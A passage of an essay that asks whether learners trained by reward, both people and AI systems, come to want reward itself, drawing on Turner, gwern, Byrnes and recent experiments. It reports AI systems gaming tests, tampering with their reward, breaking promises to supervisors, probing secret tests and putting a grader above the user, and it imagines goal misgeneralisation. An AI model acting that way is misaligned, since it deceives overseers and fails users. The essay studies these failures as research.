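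One premise of the argument about Ana is that another person's good fortune can drive her learning. Patricia Lockwood and colleagues studied this in 2016 by having people choose between symbols while lying in a brain scanner. Some symbols were more likely than others to bring a reward, and the reward went to the person choosing, to someone else, or to nobody.

People learned which symbols brought rewards for someone else, but more slowly than when the rewards were their own. In the simple learning rule, this corresponds to a lower learning rate. Suppose the rate is 0.2 for one's own rewards and 0.1 for another person's, and each reward is 1. After five rewards, the value of the right symbol would be about 0.67 when the rewards are one's own and 0.41 when they are another person's. Part of the brain's subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, which lies deep behind the forehead, tracked prediction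 errors when the reward was for someone else. More empathic people learned faster on another's behalf.

Slower learning doesn't have to mean weaker concern. With enough practice, both values approach 1, and the learning rate affects only how quickly. How much a person cares would show up in r, which is how rewarding she finds the other's gain. Someone might learn very slowly what her new colleague likes and still go to great trouble to please him.

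The gap between learning for oneself and learning for others may also change with age. In 2021, Jo Cutler and colleagues gave a similar task to 152 people aged 18 to 36 or 60 to 80. The older people learned more slowly for themselves than the younger people did, but about as well for others.

These studies support the premise that someone else's gain can produce the prediction errors that shape what a person does. They don't show what the participants ultimately wanted, because a participant could learn the right symbols in order to follow the experimenter's instructions or to feel generous.

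### Do rewards weaken young children's helping?

Very young children help others before anyone could have taught them much about the benefits of a good reputation. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg an adult has dropped. They do this even if they have to stop playing with a new toy or climb over obstacles, and even if no parent is there and nobody rewards them.

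In a 2008 study, Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-old children a material reward each time they helped, praised others, and gave a third group nothing. Later, when the children could help again, those who had received material rewards helped less than the others. The researchers concluded that early helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning that children don't do it for an outside reward, and that such rewards can weaken this motivation.

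The simple learning rule doesn't predict this. Suppose a child gets a reward of 0.5 from seeing an adult pleased, and a toy adds another 0.5. The value of helping should rise towards 1 while the toys keep coming, then sink back towards 0.5 when they stop, but not below where it started. One explanation is that the child has come to see helping as a way of getting toys, which would change the content of her desire. Similarly, if the neighbour's sister paid Ana for each visit during the spring and stopped in the summer, Ana might find that the visits had started to feel like a job.

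A simpler explanation is that the children were disappointed. A child who expects a toy and doesn't get one may refuse to help for a while out of annoyance, without changing her mind about why to help. Researchers could check this by testing the children again after a few weeks, since annoyance should pass more quickly than a new idea about why to help.

Either way, the result is evidence on whether children's helping depends on material rewards, because the children who received none kept helping. It also weakens the old argument for egoism that parents teach kindness by rewarding it, since some rewards apparently make children less helpful.

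Toddlers' helping doesn't show that they are altruists. Their parents may have rewarded them for helping long before they came to the laboratory, in which case Piccinini and Schulz would call them nonclassical altruists at best. They may also help because they enjoy an adult's approval, although children seem to learn to manage their reputations only when they are older. Batson (2009) thinks that much of the helping by children and other primates probably doesn't come from empathy. He allows that it may not be altruistic, or that altruism may have other sources. Testing whether toddlers help for approval would require an experiment like Batson's with students, in which the toddlers could get the approval without helping.

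## Whether AI systems trained by reward come to want reward

In some ways, it is easier to study whether a learner trained by reward comes to want reward itself when the learner is an AI system rather than a toddler. Unlike with a toddler, researchers can read the rule by which reward changes an AI system, and they can make two copies of the system and give them different beliefs.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. Many then put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. The reward is this score, a number used in training, and the discussion below does not depend on AI systems feeling pleasure when it is high. An AI system's "goal" here is whatever state of affairs it represents and steers towards, whether or not it has desires in the full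 human sense.

### How reward changes a policy

A system's policy is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α(r − b)∇log π(a)

Here θ (theta) stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a) is the probability it gave to the action it took. The reward is r, the average expected reward is b, and the learning rate is α. The term ∇log π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more probable. So an action becomes more probable if it earned more reward than expected and less probable if it earned less, and the size of the change in θ is proportional to the difference.

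Suppose a robot in a park finds a can and either puts it in the bin or leaves it on the grass. Its trainer gives it a reward of 1 for binning the can and 0 for leaving it. The robot has a single adjustable number, x, and bins the can with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If x starts at 0, the probability and the expected reward are both 0.5.

The robot bins the can, and the reward is 0.5 better than expected. For this simple network, the last term is 1 minus the probability of binning, which is also 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, x rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of binning rises to about 0.56. If the robot had left the can, the reward would have been 0.5 worse than expected, and the probability of binning would also have risen to about 0.56. Binning a second can raises the probability to about 0.61, and binning a third raises it to about 0.64.

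The difference r − b is a prediction error, as in the rule for Ana. Ana's rule changed an estimate of reward, which she then used to choose. The robot's rule changes how likely the action is, and the robot needn't contain any estimate of reward. The training program uses r to adjust the network, but the network may never receive r as an input.

Like Ana and Marta, two robots with larger networks could differ in what guides them. One bins the can because it has detected litter, and the other because it predicts that binning will bring a reward. They take the same action with the same probability and get the same reward, so r − b is the same for both. But the direction of the change depends on how each network produced the action, so training will probably strengthen litter detection in the first robot and reward prediction in the second. The formula therefore allows reward to become a goal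 but doesn't guarantee it.

### Turner's claim in 2022

In 2022 many people expected that very capable systems trained by reward would pursue reward above everything else. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thought the word "reward" misled people and suggested replacing it with "cognition-updater", because reward changes how a system thinks.

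His example of going for pizza with friends after work makes the same point as Ana's and Marta's visits. The first bite strengthens the thoughts that led the person there, so she comes to care more about reward itself mainly if she was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

Turner also imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish away. The robot later works out what the button does, and Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself. Its rewards have strengthened thoughts about rubbish. If it started pressing the button, it would turn itself into a robot that cares about buttons, and less rubbish would get put away. A robot that wants the rubbish gone therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

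One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that natural selection favoured spreading genes without producing people who aim to spread them. He adds that if a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. This is a good answer to the claim that selection guarantees a reward-seeking goal. But the same reasoning implies that selection doesn't favour the intended goal over reward either, as long as the two always go together in training.

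Turner later narrowed his claims. He had said that in policy-gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and a network might do this by developing new computations. Premise 1 of the argument about Ana, that reward strengthens whatever representation was guiding the agent, is therefore a reasonable guess about AI systems rather than a law of how they learn. In 2023 he added that the essay was about "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world to plan with. He had acknowledged from the start that some people care about reward for its own sake, so AI systems might too.

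### The button or the bin

Turner's essay also contains a test. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The robot would have to choose between these outcomes:

- Someone presses the button, and the can stays on the grass.
- The can goes in the bin, and nobody presses the button.

This is much like offering Ana the pill that would make her believe her neighbour had recovered. It separates two outcomes that nearly always occur together.

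The test is about behaviour, though, and Turner says a system could meet his definition without representing reward at all. A robot that pressed the button out of habit would count, although a habit has no goal. A robot might also take over the button for the sake of the litter. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope pointed out that an AI system would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the system's values. If the robot then locked the button away and went back to work, it wanted to protect its goal, but if it sat pressing the button all day, wanting reward would be a much better explanation.

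### What Turner changed his mind about

Over the next few years, language models became known for "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the phrase covers two kinds of behaviour. Reward optimisation is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by altering the mechanism that produces it (reward tampering). Specification gaming is earning high reward through an unintended solution to the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that does a calculation might just write in the answers that will pass the tests. Turner thinks that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

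It isn't always easy to tell whether a model has changed its reward calculation or only falsified an input to it. One commenter on the post mentioned a model that, when told to make a program run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed 0. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, supplies input to the reward calculation and is not part of it. On that view, the model falsified an input without changing the calculation.

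Turner revised one of his arguments. He had thought that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns a lot about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may think "this will get a high score" on its first task, and training can then strengthen that thought.

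He has two other reasons for now considering reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and may act it out once it takes itself to be one. He also thinks it would be quite easy to make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Pretraining gives a model the concept of reward, but also the concept of someone else's welfare, because the texts it learns from are full of people who look after one another. Training by reward can then strengthen both concepts.

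Turner still forecasts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if someone published a credible result in which a system met all of these conditions:

- It chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- It acquired this tendency from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
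- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

He also predicts that nobody will show that such a tendency comes from reinforcement learning itself rather than from stereotypes about AI. Researchers might show this, for example, by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI.

Turner deserves credit for stating conditions clear enough to check, but the third makes the forecast rather hard to prove wrong. A model that cared only about its score would never meet that condition if it always got a good score by working honestly.

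### Gwern's objection and the capable planner

The writer gwern thinks Turner's claim holds only for a narrow, mostly outdated class of systems, and that current language models do optimise reward. He argues that even a simple policy-gradient method can produce a system that pursues reward, although the method itself involves no such aim.

His example is a choice between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever because that one gives the reward. If someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling the left one. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. It trains through many swaps and learns that a run of zeros means the levers have changed places. After training, when its adjustable numbers are frozen, it will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then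 switch.

The two networks differ in much the same way as Garson's two kinds of hedonism. Only further training can change what the first network does, just as Ana's desire, according to reinforcement hedonism, fades only as her visits go unrewarded. The second network responds to information about reward, as Marta would if she heard that visiting the sick no longer cheers people up.

Gwern's example shows that the training method doesn't determine what the trained system pursues, and he accepts that a method that plans can also produce a system that doesn't optimise reward. The example is weaker evidence that language models want reward. The people in Lockwood's experiment also used rewards as information when they learned which symbols paid someone else, and they would presumably have switched if the symbols had changed places, so using reward to find out what works isn't the same as wanting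 it. The lever network has nothing else to want, because the levers produce only reward, but a language model's tasks have other results too. Gwern also cites reward hacking, but a model might do that simply to pass the tests.

Another argument is that capable planners will come to pursue reward. A system that can foresee the results of its actions can also foresee which actions will bring reward. If it ranks its plans by predicted reward, it will pursue reward more strictly as its foresight improves, and at some point it should notice ways to get reward without doing the task.

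People are a hard case for this argument, because they plan but most say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine. One answer is that people are bad at adding up future reward, so the vivid thought of abandoning their families outweighs years of bliss. But this has the same weakness as the hedonist's earlier reply about the unpleasantness of choosing.

The argument also assumes that the planner ranks its plans by predicted reward, much as Morillo assumed that the brain events behind Ana's motivation must be what she wants. A planner could instead rank plans by how much litter each would leave in the park. Better foresight would then help it clear litter, and it would see the button as a threat to its work.

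A more persuasive version starts from the variety of tasks. A robot that only picks up litter can do well by caring about litter, but a language model may train on sums, programs and poems, which have almost nothing in common except that something grades them. The thought "what will the grader accept?" helps with all of them, so every task can strengthen it, while thoughts about rhyme get stronger only when the model writes verse. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, though he added that training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect further reinforcement learning to make models seek reward more.

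### Four goals that look alike

Suppose a language model has learned to write programs, and a grader has rewarded it whenever the programs passed certain tests. It might now have any of these goals:

| Possible goal | What would fulfil it |
|---|---|
| A program that does what the user needs | A working program, even if the tests wrongly fail it |
| Passing the tests | Passed tests, even if the model wrote in the answers |
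| The grader's approval | A favourable judgement, whatever the grader based it on |
| A high reward number | A high number, even if no grader looked at the work |

Whenever writing a good program is the easiest way to pass, all four goals lead to the same behaviour. Only the last is reward-seeking in the strict sense. Any of the four could also be instrumental. For example, a model might want the grader's approval only because it expects developers to retrain it if the grader disapproves.

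One commenter on Turner's post thinks that models like OpenAI's o3 are closest to the second row, because they want to "solve the task" in a sense that allows interfering with the tests but probably wouldn't alter the number. Another commenter doubts that this matters, because a model that games the tests and one that wants the number will behave alike except in the rare case where they can change the number. That may be right for someone deciding whether to trust the model, but the difference matters here because reward has given the model that games the tests a goal other than reward itself.

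### Reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024, comes closest to testing the last row directly. The researchers trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave them the opportunity to change their own reward function. Turner reports that they did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, about one in 4,000. He takes this as support for his view, since the reward function was clearly broken and the models nearly always left it alone.

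Højmark and colleagues cite the same experiment as a warning that a reward-seeking system might eventually try to take control of the reward process. Both readings are reasonable. The low rate is good evidence that this model had no strong, general goal of raising the number. But the model may seldom have noticed that it could change the function, or may have learned from other training not to change such things. The result is also little evidence about whether it wanted the grader's approval. In the eight cases, the model may simply have tried another trick after practising a series of them.

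### What models learn from reward hacking

Other experiments examine what happens to a model after it learns to hack its rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two such models, one based on OpenAI's o3-mini and the other on GPT-4o. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, which looks for bad behaviour well beyond the coding tasks where the hacking occurred. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they tested the models for deception on three further sets of questions. They conclude that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour. An internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" was also more active in the GPT-4o model than in a version that hadn't learned to hack.

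*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer effect. Misalignment scores rose when the models began to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where the models never learned to. The effect largely disappeared with "inoculation prompts", training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable. Models trained with them scored much like models that had never hacked.

If hacking did its damage by making models want reward, it would be surprising for the prompt to affect the damage, because a hack that passes the tests earns its reward whatever the prompt says. A more natural explanation is that a model learns what kind of system it is from what it does. A model that hacks when the prompt forbids it learns to be a system that breaks rules, while one that hacks with permission learns to be a system that does what people ask. Neither lesson requires the model to want reward, although the results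 don't rule that out.

The researchers also used documents to try to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief more often afterwards, even in debate and under prompts designed to change its mind, but it still became misaligned. A model's stated beliefs about hacking therefore seem to be a poor guide to what it has learned from hacking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

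One could learn more by changing what a model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other on documents that say the reverse.
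3. Give both copies a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish without it.

These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

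A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The documents have to describe the grader as disagreeing with someone else because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must want it to obey the law. Similarly, a model that only wanted to help its users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share it. It can't assume this if the documents describe users as disagreeing with the grader.

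The result is hard to explain by habit alone. The copies had the same training history until the researchers gave them different documents, and those documents described what the grader rewards without showing any model acting on it. So, at least in these tasks, the late version of o3 responded to information about reward, as gwern's second network does. The early version responded much less, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency.

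The researchers found a similar pattern in choices with no moral stakes, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 sided with the grader more and more on average, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one of the style choices. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

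These results weaken the claim that training by reward leaves models indifferent to reward. But they don't meet the conditions of Turner's forecast, because no model tried to influence the reward signal, and they don't quite amount to his test. When o3 broke its promise, it both finished the task and did what it believed the grader rewarded, so it didn't have to choose between them. The other copy, which believed the grader rewarded honesty, comes closer because it usually left the task unfinished. But a model might keep a promise anyway, so only the comparison between the copies shows that beliefs about the grader affected what they did.

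The experiment also does not establish the model's ultimate goal, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to avoid modification or gain influence later. It might also have learned to treat the grader's standard as the definition of a job well done, much as some students think an essay is good if it gets a good mark. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the finding may not hold for models that have also had safety training.

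### Reading motives from what models write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to make their motives easier to find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by the same researchers, describes a case in which a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

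Turner points out that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do this" has several possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way its training texts describe AI systems. It may also want reward, either as an end or as a means to something else. The number 4 at least shows that the model put the supposed grader's preference above the user's, but not which explanation is right.

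A model can also reason that it should behave well to satisfy the grader. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to follow the users' wishes because it thinks graders will reward that. Marta would visit the sick man for a similar reason, and someone who saw only the behaviour would have no cause for suspicion in either case.

A model may be aware of a grader without mentioning it in writing. According to the same paper, Anthropic looked inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of this awareness in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which shows that the representation influenced what the model did. But a model influenced in this way may still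 care about things other than reward, just as an exam candidate who changes her answers with the examiner in mind may still care about the subject.

According to Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code in its submissions to find out about the secret tests used to score a task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

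A model might want to know about the tests in order to get a high score, or to work out what unclear instructions require. Or this knowledge may have been useful in so many earlier tasks that the model now wants it for its own sake, as Mill's miser wants money. One way to find out would be to tell the model truthfully that its score is already final. If it wanted to know about the tests only to raise its score, and it believed this, it should lose interest in them at once.

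## Whether a learned goal follows others' welfare or only its signs

A learner can avoid wanting reward and still end up with the wrong goal. Ana got her reward on days when her neighbour was better, but he usually looked better too, and he smiled and thanked her. The learning rule gives credit to whatever is present when the reward arrives, so she may have come to want him to smile. It would be odd to call that desire selfish, because it is about him. But it isn't a desire for his welfare, and it would give her little reason to help him if he smiled while in pain.

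### Four goals that fit the same history

Ana's visits could have taught her to want any of four things: that he be well, that he seem well to her, that he think well of her, or that she get the reward signal. On an ordinary afternoon they all recommend that she go round and make him some lunch. Less ordinary situations separate them:

- **Unseen help.** While he is asleep, she notices that the battery in his smoke alarm is dead. She could replace it without anyone ever knowing.
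- **A faked smile.** He says he is fine, but she suspects that he is hiding pain.
- **A chance to look away.** He is having a bad week, and she has a good excuse not to visit.
- **Resented help.** He needs a doctor, and he will be furious with her if she calls one.

| What Ana wants | Unseen help | A faked smile | A chance to look away | Resented help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That he be well | Replace the battery | Find out what is wrong | Visit him | Call the doctor, unless overruling him would do more harm |
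| That he seem well to her | Leave it, since he will look the same | Accept the smile and ask nothing | Stay at home and avoid news of him | Do whatever leaves him looking happier |
| That he think well of her | Leave it, or find a way to mention it | Ask only if he would like her to | Visit him, because he would notice her absence | Don't call |
| That she get the reward signal | Leave it, unless doing it feels good | Accept the smile if it is rewarding | Stay at home if the visit would be unpleasant | Do whatever brings more reward |

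The advice in the last row depends on what triggers the reward signal. If her reward comes from his seeming well, wanting the reward and wanting him to seem well will nearly always lead to the same choice. They would lead to different choices only if something, such as a device in her brain, could produce the signal directly.

The top row isn't completely clear either. Whether calling the doctor serves his welfare depends partly on how much he values making his own decisions. People who agree that Ana should care about his welfare can still disagree about that.

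### Sympathy and looking away

In Byrnes's account of sympathy, the reward depends on how the other person seems to be doing. If Ana realises that her neighbour is faking his smile, he no longer seems well to her, and the smile stops being rewarding. But the faked smile stays rewarding as long as she doesn't find out, and she may prefer not to.

When a friend's suffering brings Ana negative reward, she can stop it by helping him, but also by changing what she notices or believes. Byrnes lists five ways in which a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering:

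- She doesn't think about him.
- She thinks about him, but not as a person. For example, she might attend to a deformity and not to his face.
- She sees him as an enemy.
- He seems unimportant to her.
- She believes he is doing well when he isn't.

A woman who has stopped visiting a sick friend may start to think that he was always rather difficult, or that he must have plenty of other visitors, or she may think about something else. Each of these can happen by accident, but each also makes her feel better, so she has a motive to bring it about. Byrnes thinks people do all three, and that thinking about something else is the simplest.

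Under the learning rule, looking away could become a lasting habit. Suppose that each visit during a bad month brings Ana a reward of −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of visiting falls from 0 to about −0.34 after five visits, while the value of staying at home is still 0. If she then stays at home, she has no more visits to learn from, so the value of visiting will still be about −0.34 when he is well again and would be good company.

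Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests, as partial explanations, that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion, that anxiety can hold their attention on something unpleasant, and that love probably involves separate drives.

None of this shows that Ana wants her neighbour only to *seem* well. The drive responds to his apparent welfare, but the thought it strengthened may have been about his actual welfare. If so, she has a reason to visit him in a bad week, because he will get worse without her. But the same drive also rewards her for not thinking about him, so she may want him to be well and still find excuses to stay at home.

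Sympathy can also lead people to override someone's wishes, and Byrnes gives lobotomies as a historical example. If Ana wanted only that her neighbour feel good, she would have some reason to put him in Nozick's experience machine against his will, or to slip an antidepressant into his tea. The neighbour's feelings are closer to his welfare than his smile is, but many people who refuse the machine would say that feelings aren't all that matters.

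Well-meant sympathy can fail to help. People tend to assume that others like what they like, so if Ana loves company when she is ill, she might sit for hours with a sick man who would rather sleep. She might also comfort him today in a way that makes him worse off next month.

### Whether approval reward is self-regarding

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from drugging their friends' tea. Ana's neighbour would be horrified to find out about the antidepressant, so the thought of giving it to him feels bad to her.

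Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, uses this drive to explain a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks normal people would say we should try a different way of helping if the creatures we are trying to help really dislike the current one. Approval may be part of the explanation, but someone who cared only about her neighbour's welfare would probably say the same, because the neighbour's objections are evidence that the help isn't doing him good, and because most people hate being overruled.

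Approval Reward could also explain why Ana might replace the battery when nobody will know. Byrnes thinks that imagining someone's approval brings a faint version of the reward, and that people may do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He calls the feeling pride. Being certain that nobody will find out needn't remove it, just as someone may feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside, even though the spider can't get out. But he thinks the effect may be very small then, and he expects people to break some rules when they are confident of getting away with it.

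The same drive also leads people to compete for credit, hide their mistakes, flatter and lie. If the neighbour needs a doctor but doesn't want one, the drive gives Ana a reason to say nothing.

The drive clearly refers to Ana, since it responds to what others feel about her, but the desires it produces may not be about her. Byrnes imagines someone about to give a woman named Zoe some good news. One theory is that this person looks forward to Zoe liking them more. Byrnes thinks they usually have a simpler thought in mind, that Zoe will be happy to hear the news. He calls this a minor disagreement because both theories predict roughly the same behaviour.

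The main question for the dispute about egoism is which thought the reward of approval strengthens. If it strengthens the thought of Zoe's happiness, approval has helped to produce a desire for someone else's happiness. But if it strengthens the thought of being liked, the desire it produces is for something for oneself.

The two desires would also lead to slightly different behaviour. Suppose a colleague could tell Zoe the news sooner. Someone who wants Zoe to be happy should be glad to let him, while someone who wants to be liked would rather tell her herself. Batson's high-empathy participants cheered up when the other student escaped the shocks, no matter who was responsible, so they don't seem to have wanted only credit.

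Many desires probably fall in between. According to Byrnes, the desires people endorse on reflection are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and the people they admire. Ana may want to be kind, and picture an aunt she respects watching her. Her desire is partly about herself and depends on whom she pictures. One reader of the essay claims to have replaced their own imagined judge with a fictional character, and to have then felt proud of acting selfishly. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a person whose kindness depends on imagined approval could lose that kindness if they came to admire someone else.

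### Goals that training leaves open

AI systems can pick up the wrong goal in a similar way. In *goal misgeneralisation*, which Shah and colleagues described in 2022, a system learns a goal that earns high reward in training, then competently pursues it in new situations even though it no longer matches what the trainers wanted. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because more than one goal fits it.

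How strongly training favours a goal of welfare over a goal of its signs depends heavily on how often those signs are misleading during training. For example, a robot might look after Ana's neighbour and get a reward of 1 whenever he is really well after its visit. If he fakes his smile on one visit in a hundred, a robot that aims at his welfare could average 1.00, and one that aims at his smile could average 0.99. Training that maximises the average reward would barely favour the first robot.

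*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such training is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation if the situations that separate the goals are rare enough. The paper proposes a method that makes the worst regret as small as possible, where regret is the gap between the reward a system got in a situation and the most it could have got there. When the smile is fake, the smile-seeking robot has a regret of 1 and the welfare-seeking robot has a regret of 0, so the method strongly favours the welfare-seeking robot. The paper also proves that this method resists goal misgeneralisation in the kind of setting it studies.

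This helps only if whoever gives the reward can tell that the smile is fake. If they also judge by the smile, the smile-seeking robot has zero regret.

Nobody can tell from the reward alone which goal a system will learn in such cases, but the result isn't random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object such as a red cross in small mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. It could score equally well by pursuing red things or crosses. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object they reached first.

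Across 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Most agents' choices depended more on shape than colour, although the reward didn't favour either. Image-processing networks of this kind apparently learn more easily from shapes.

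These agents are simple, and a cross has no welfare. But if other systems also pick up whatever is easiest to detect, the robot may learn to pursue smiles rather than a man's welfare, because smiles are much easier to detect.

### Rewarding the steps towards recovery

Sometimes the reward itself is slightly wrong, because people mix up what they want with what leads to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant might conclude that she enjoys vegetables, when she dislikes them and eats them for her health. It would then cook more vegetables, although she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

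That mistake seems harmless, but their main result is that even a small confusion of this kind can have the worst possible outcome. Their simplest example has three states, which one can picture as a robot running a physiotherapy clinic with one bed. With some made-up numbers, it works like this:

- The robot spends about 100 days waiting for a patient, and these days are worth 0.
- The patient then does a day of painful exercises, which is worth −1.
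- The next day the patient recovers, which is worth 20, and the robot goes back to waiting.

The robot earns 19 points every 102 days this way, or about 0.19 a day. Now suppose the people who score its work give a day of exercises 1 point instead of the correct −1, because they know that the exercises lead to recovery. Curing patients now earns 21 points every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day. Keeping one patient at the exercises forever earns 1 point a day, so the robot never lets anybody recover. Under the correct scores, this policy earns −1 a day, and no other policy would be worse.

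Marklund and colleagues describe the mistaken reward as a mixture:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the correct reward for a state, and V is the state's value, the reward a person expects to follow from it compared with the average. β (beta), which is more than 0 and at most 1, measures how far the person has confused the two. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, a system that maximises r̂ in this example will do as badly as possible if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait afterwards is long enough.

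People can easily produce such a reward by accident. A common way to train AI systems is to show people two short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and work out a reward from their answers. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. But if a clip shows a patient starting to exercise, people may prefer it because they expect the patient to recover later. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way and compare single steps, then with enough data the method learns V instead of r.

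Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which used a learned reward to train an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand washing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value these short successes might ask for one-minute efforts forever, since a cured patient would bring it no more reward. Its goal would be hard to call selfish, because it would be entirely about the patient. But the patient would be better off with a therapist who cared only about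 money and had to cure people to get paid.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof about small confusions covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely where the outcome that matters can't happen often and a step towards it can go on indefinitely.

Ana's case has both features. She got her reward each time she found her neighbour a little better, and he can't get any better once he has fully recovered. If she came to value his improvement as an end in itself, as Mill's miser values money, she might be happiest if he kept relapsing, because he could then keep improving.

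### Helping by widening someone's choices

A helper could try to avoid using signs of welfare. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), the helper doesn't know what the other agent, called the leader, wants. Its reward depends only on how many options the leader has, because more options help with almost any goal.

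The simplest measure counts the places the leader could reach within a certain number of moves. Another, called immediate choice, uses the entropy of the leader's next move:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible move, and Σ means adding up the results for all the moves. H is 2 if the leader is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and 0 if it is certain to go left.

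The method worked well in several small games:

- **Door.** A door separated the leader from an apple, and it stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although their reward never mentioned the apple.
- **Foraging.** Two agents had to cooperate to pick each apple. The helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.
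- **Tag.** Three helpers learned to protect the leader from its pursuers. The pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because captures are too rare to teach much.

But in another test, the apple was in a dead-end corridor. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to preserve the leader's options, because it would have had few places to go once inside. This kept the leader from the apple, which was the only thing it wanted. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way, and their settings also worked well in the door test. But someone who didn't know about the apple would have found it hard to tell which helper was doing the right thing.

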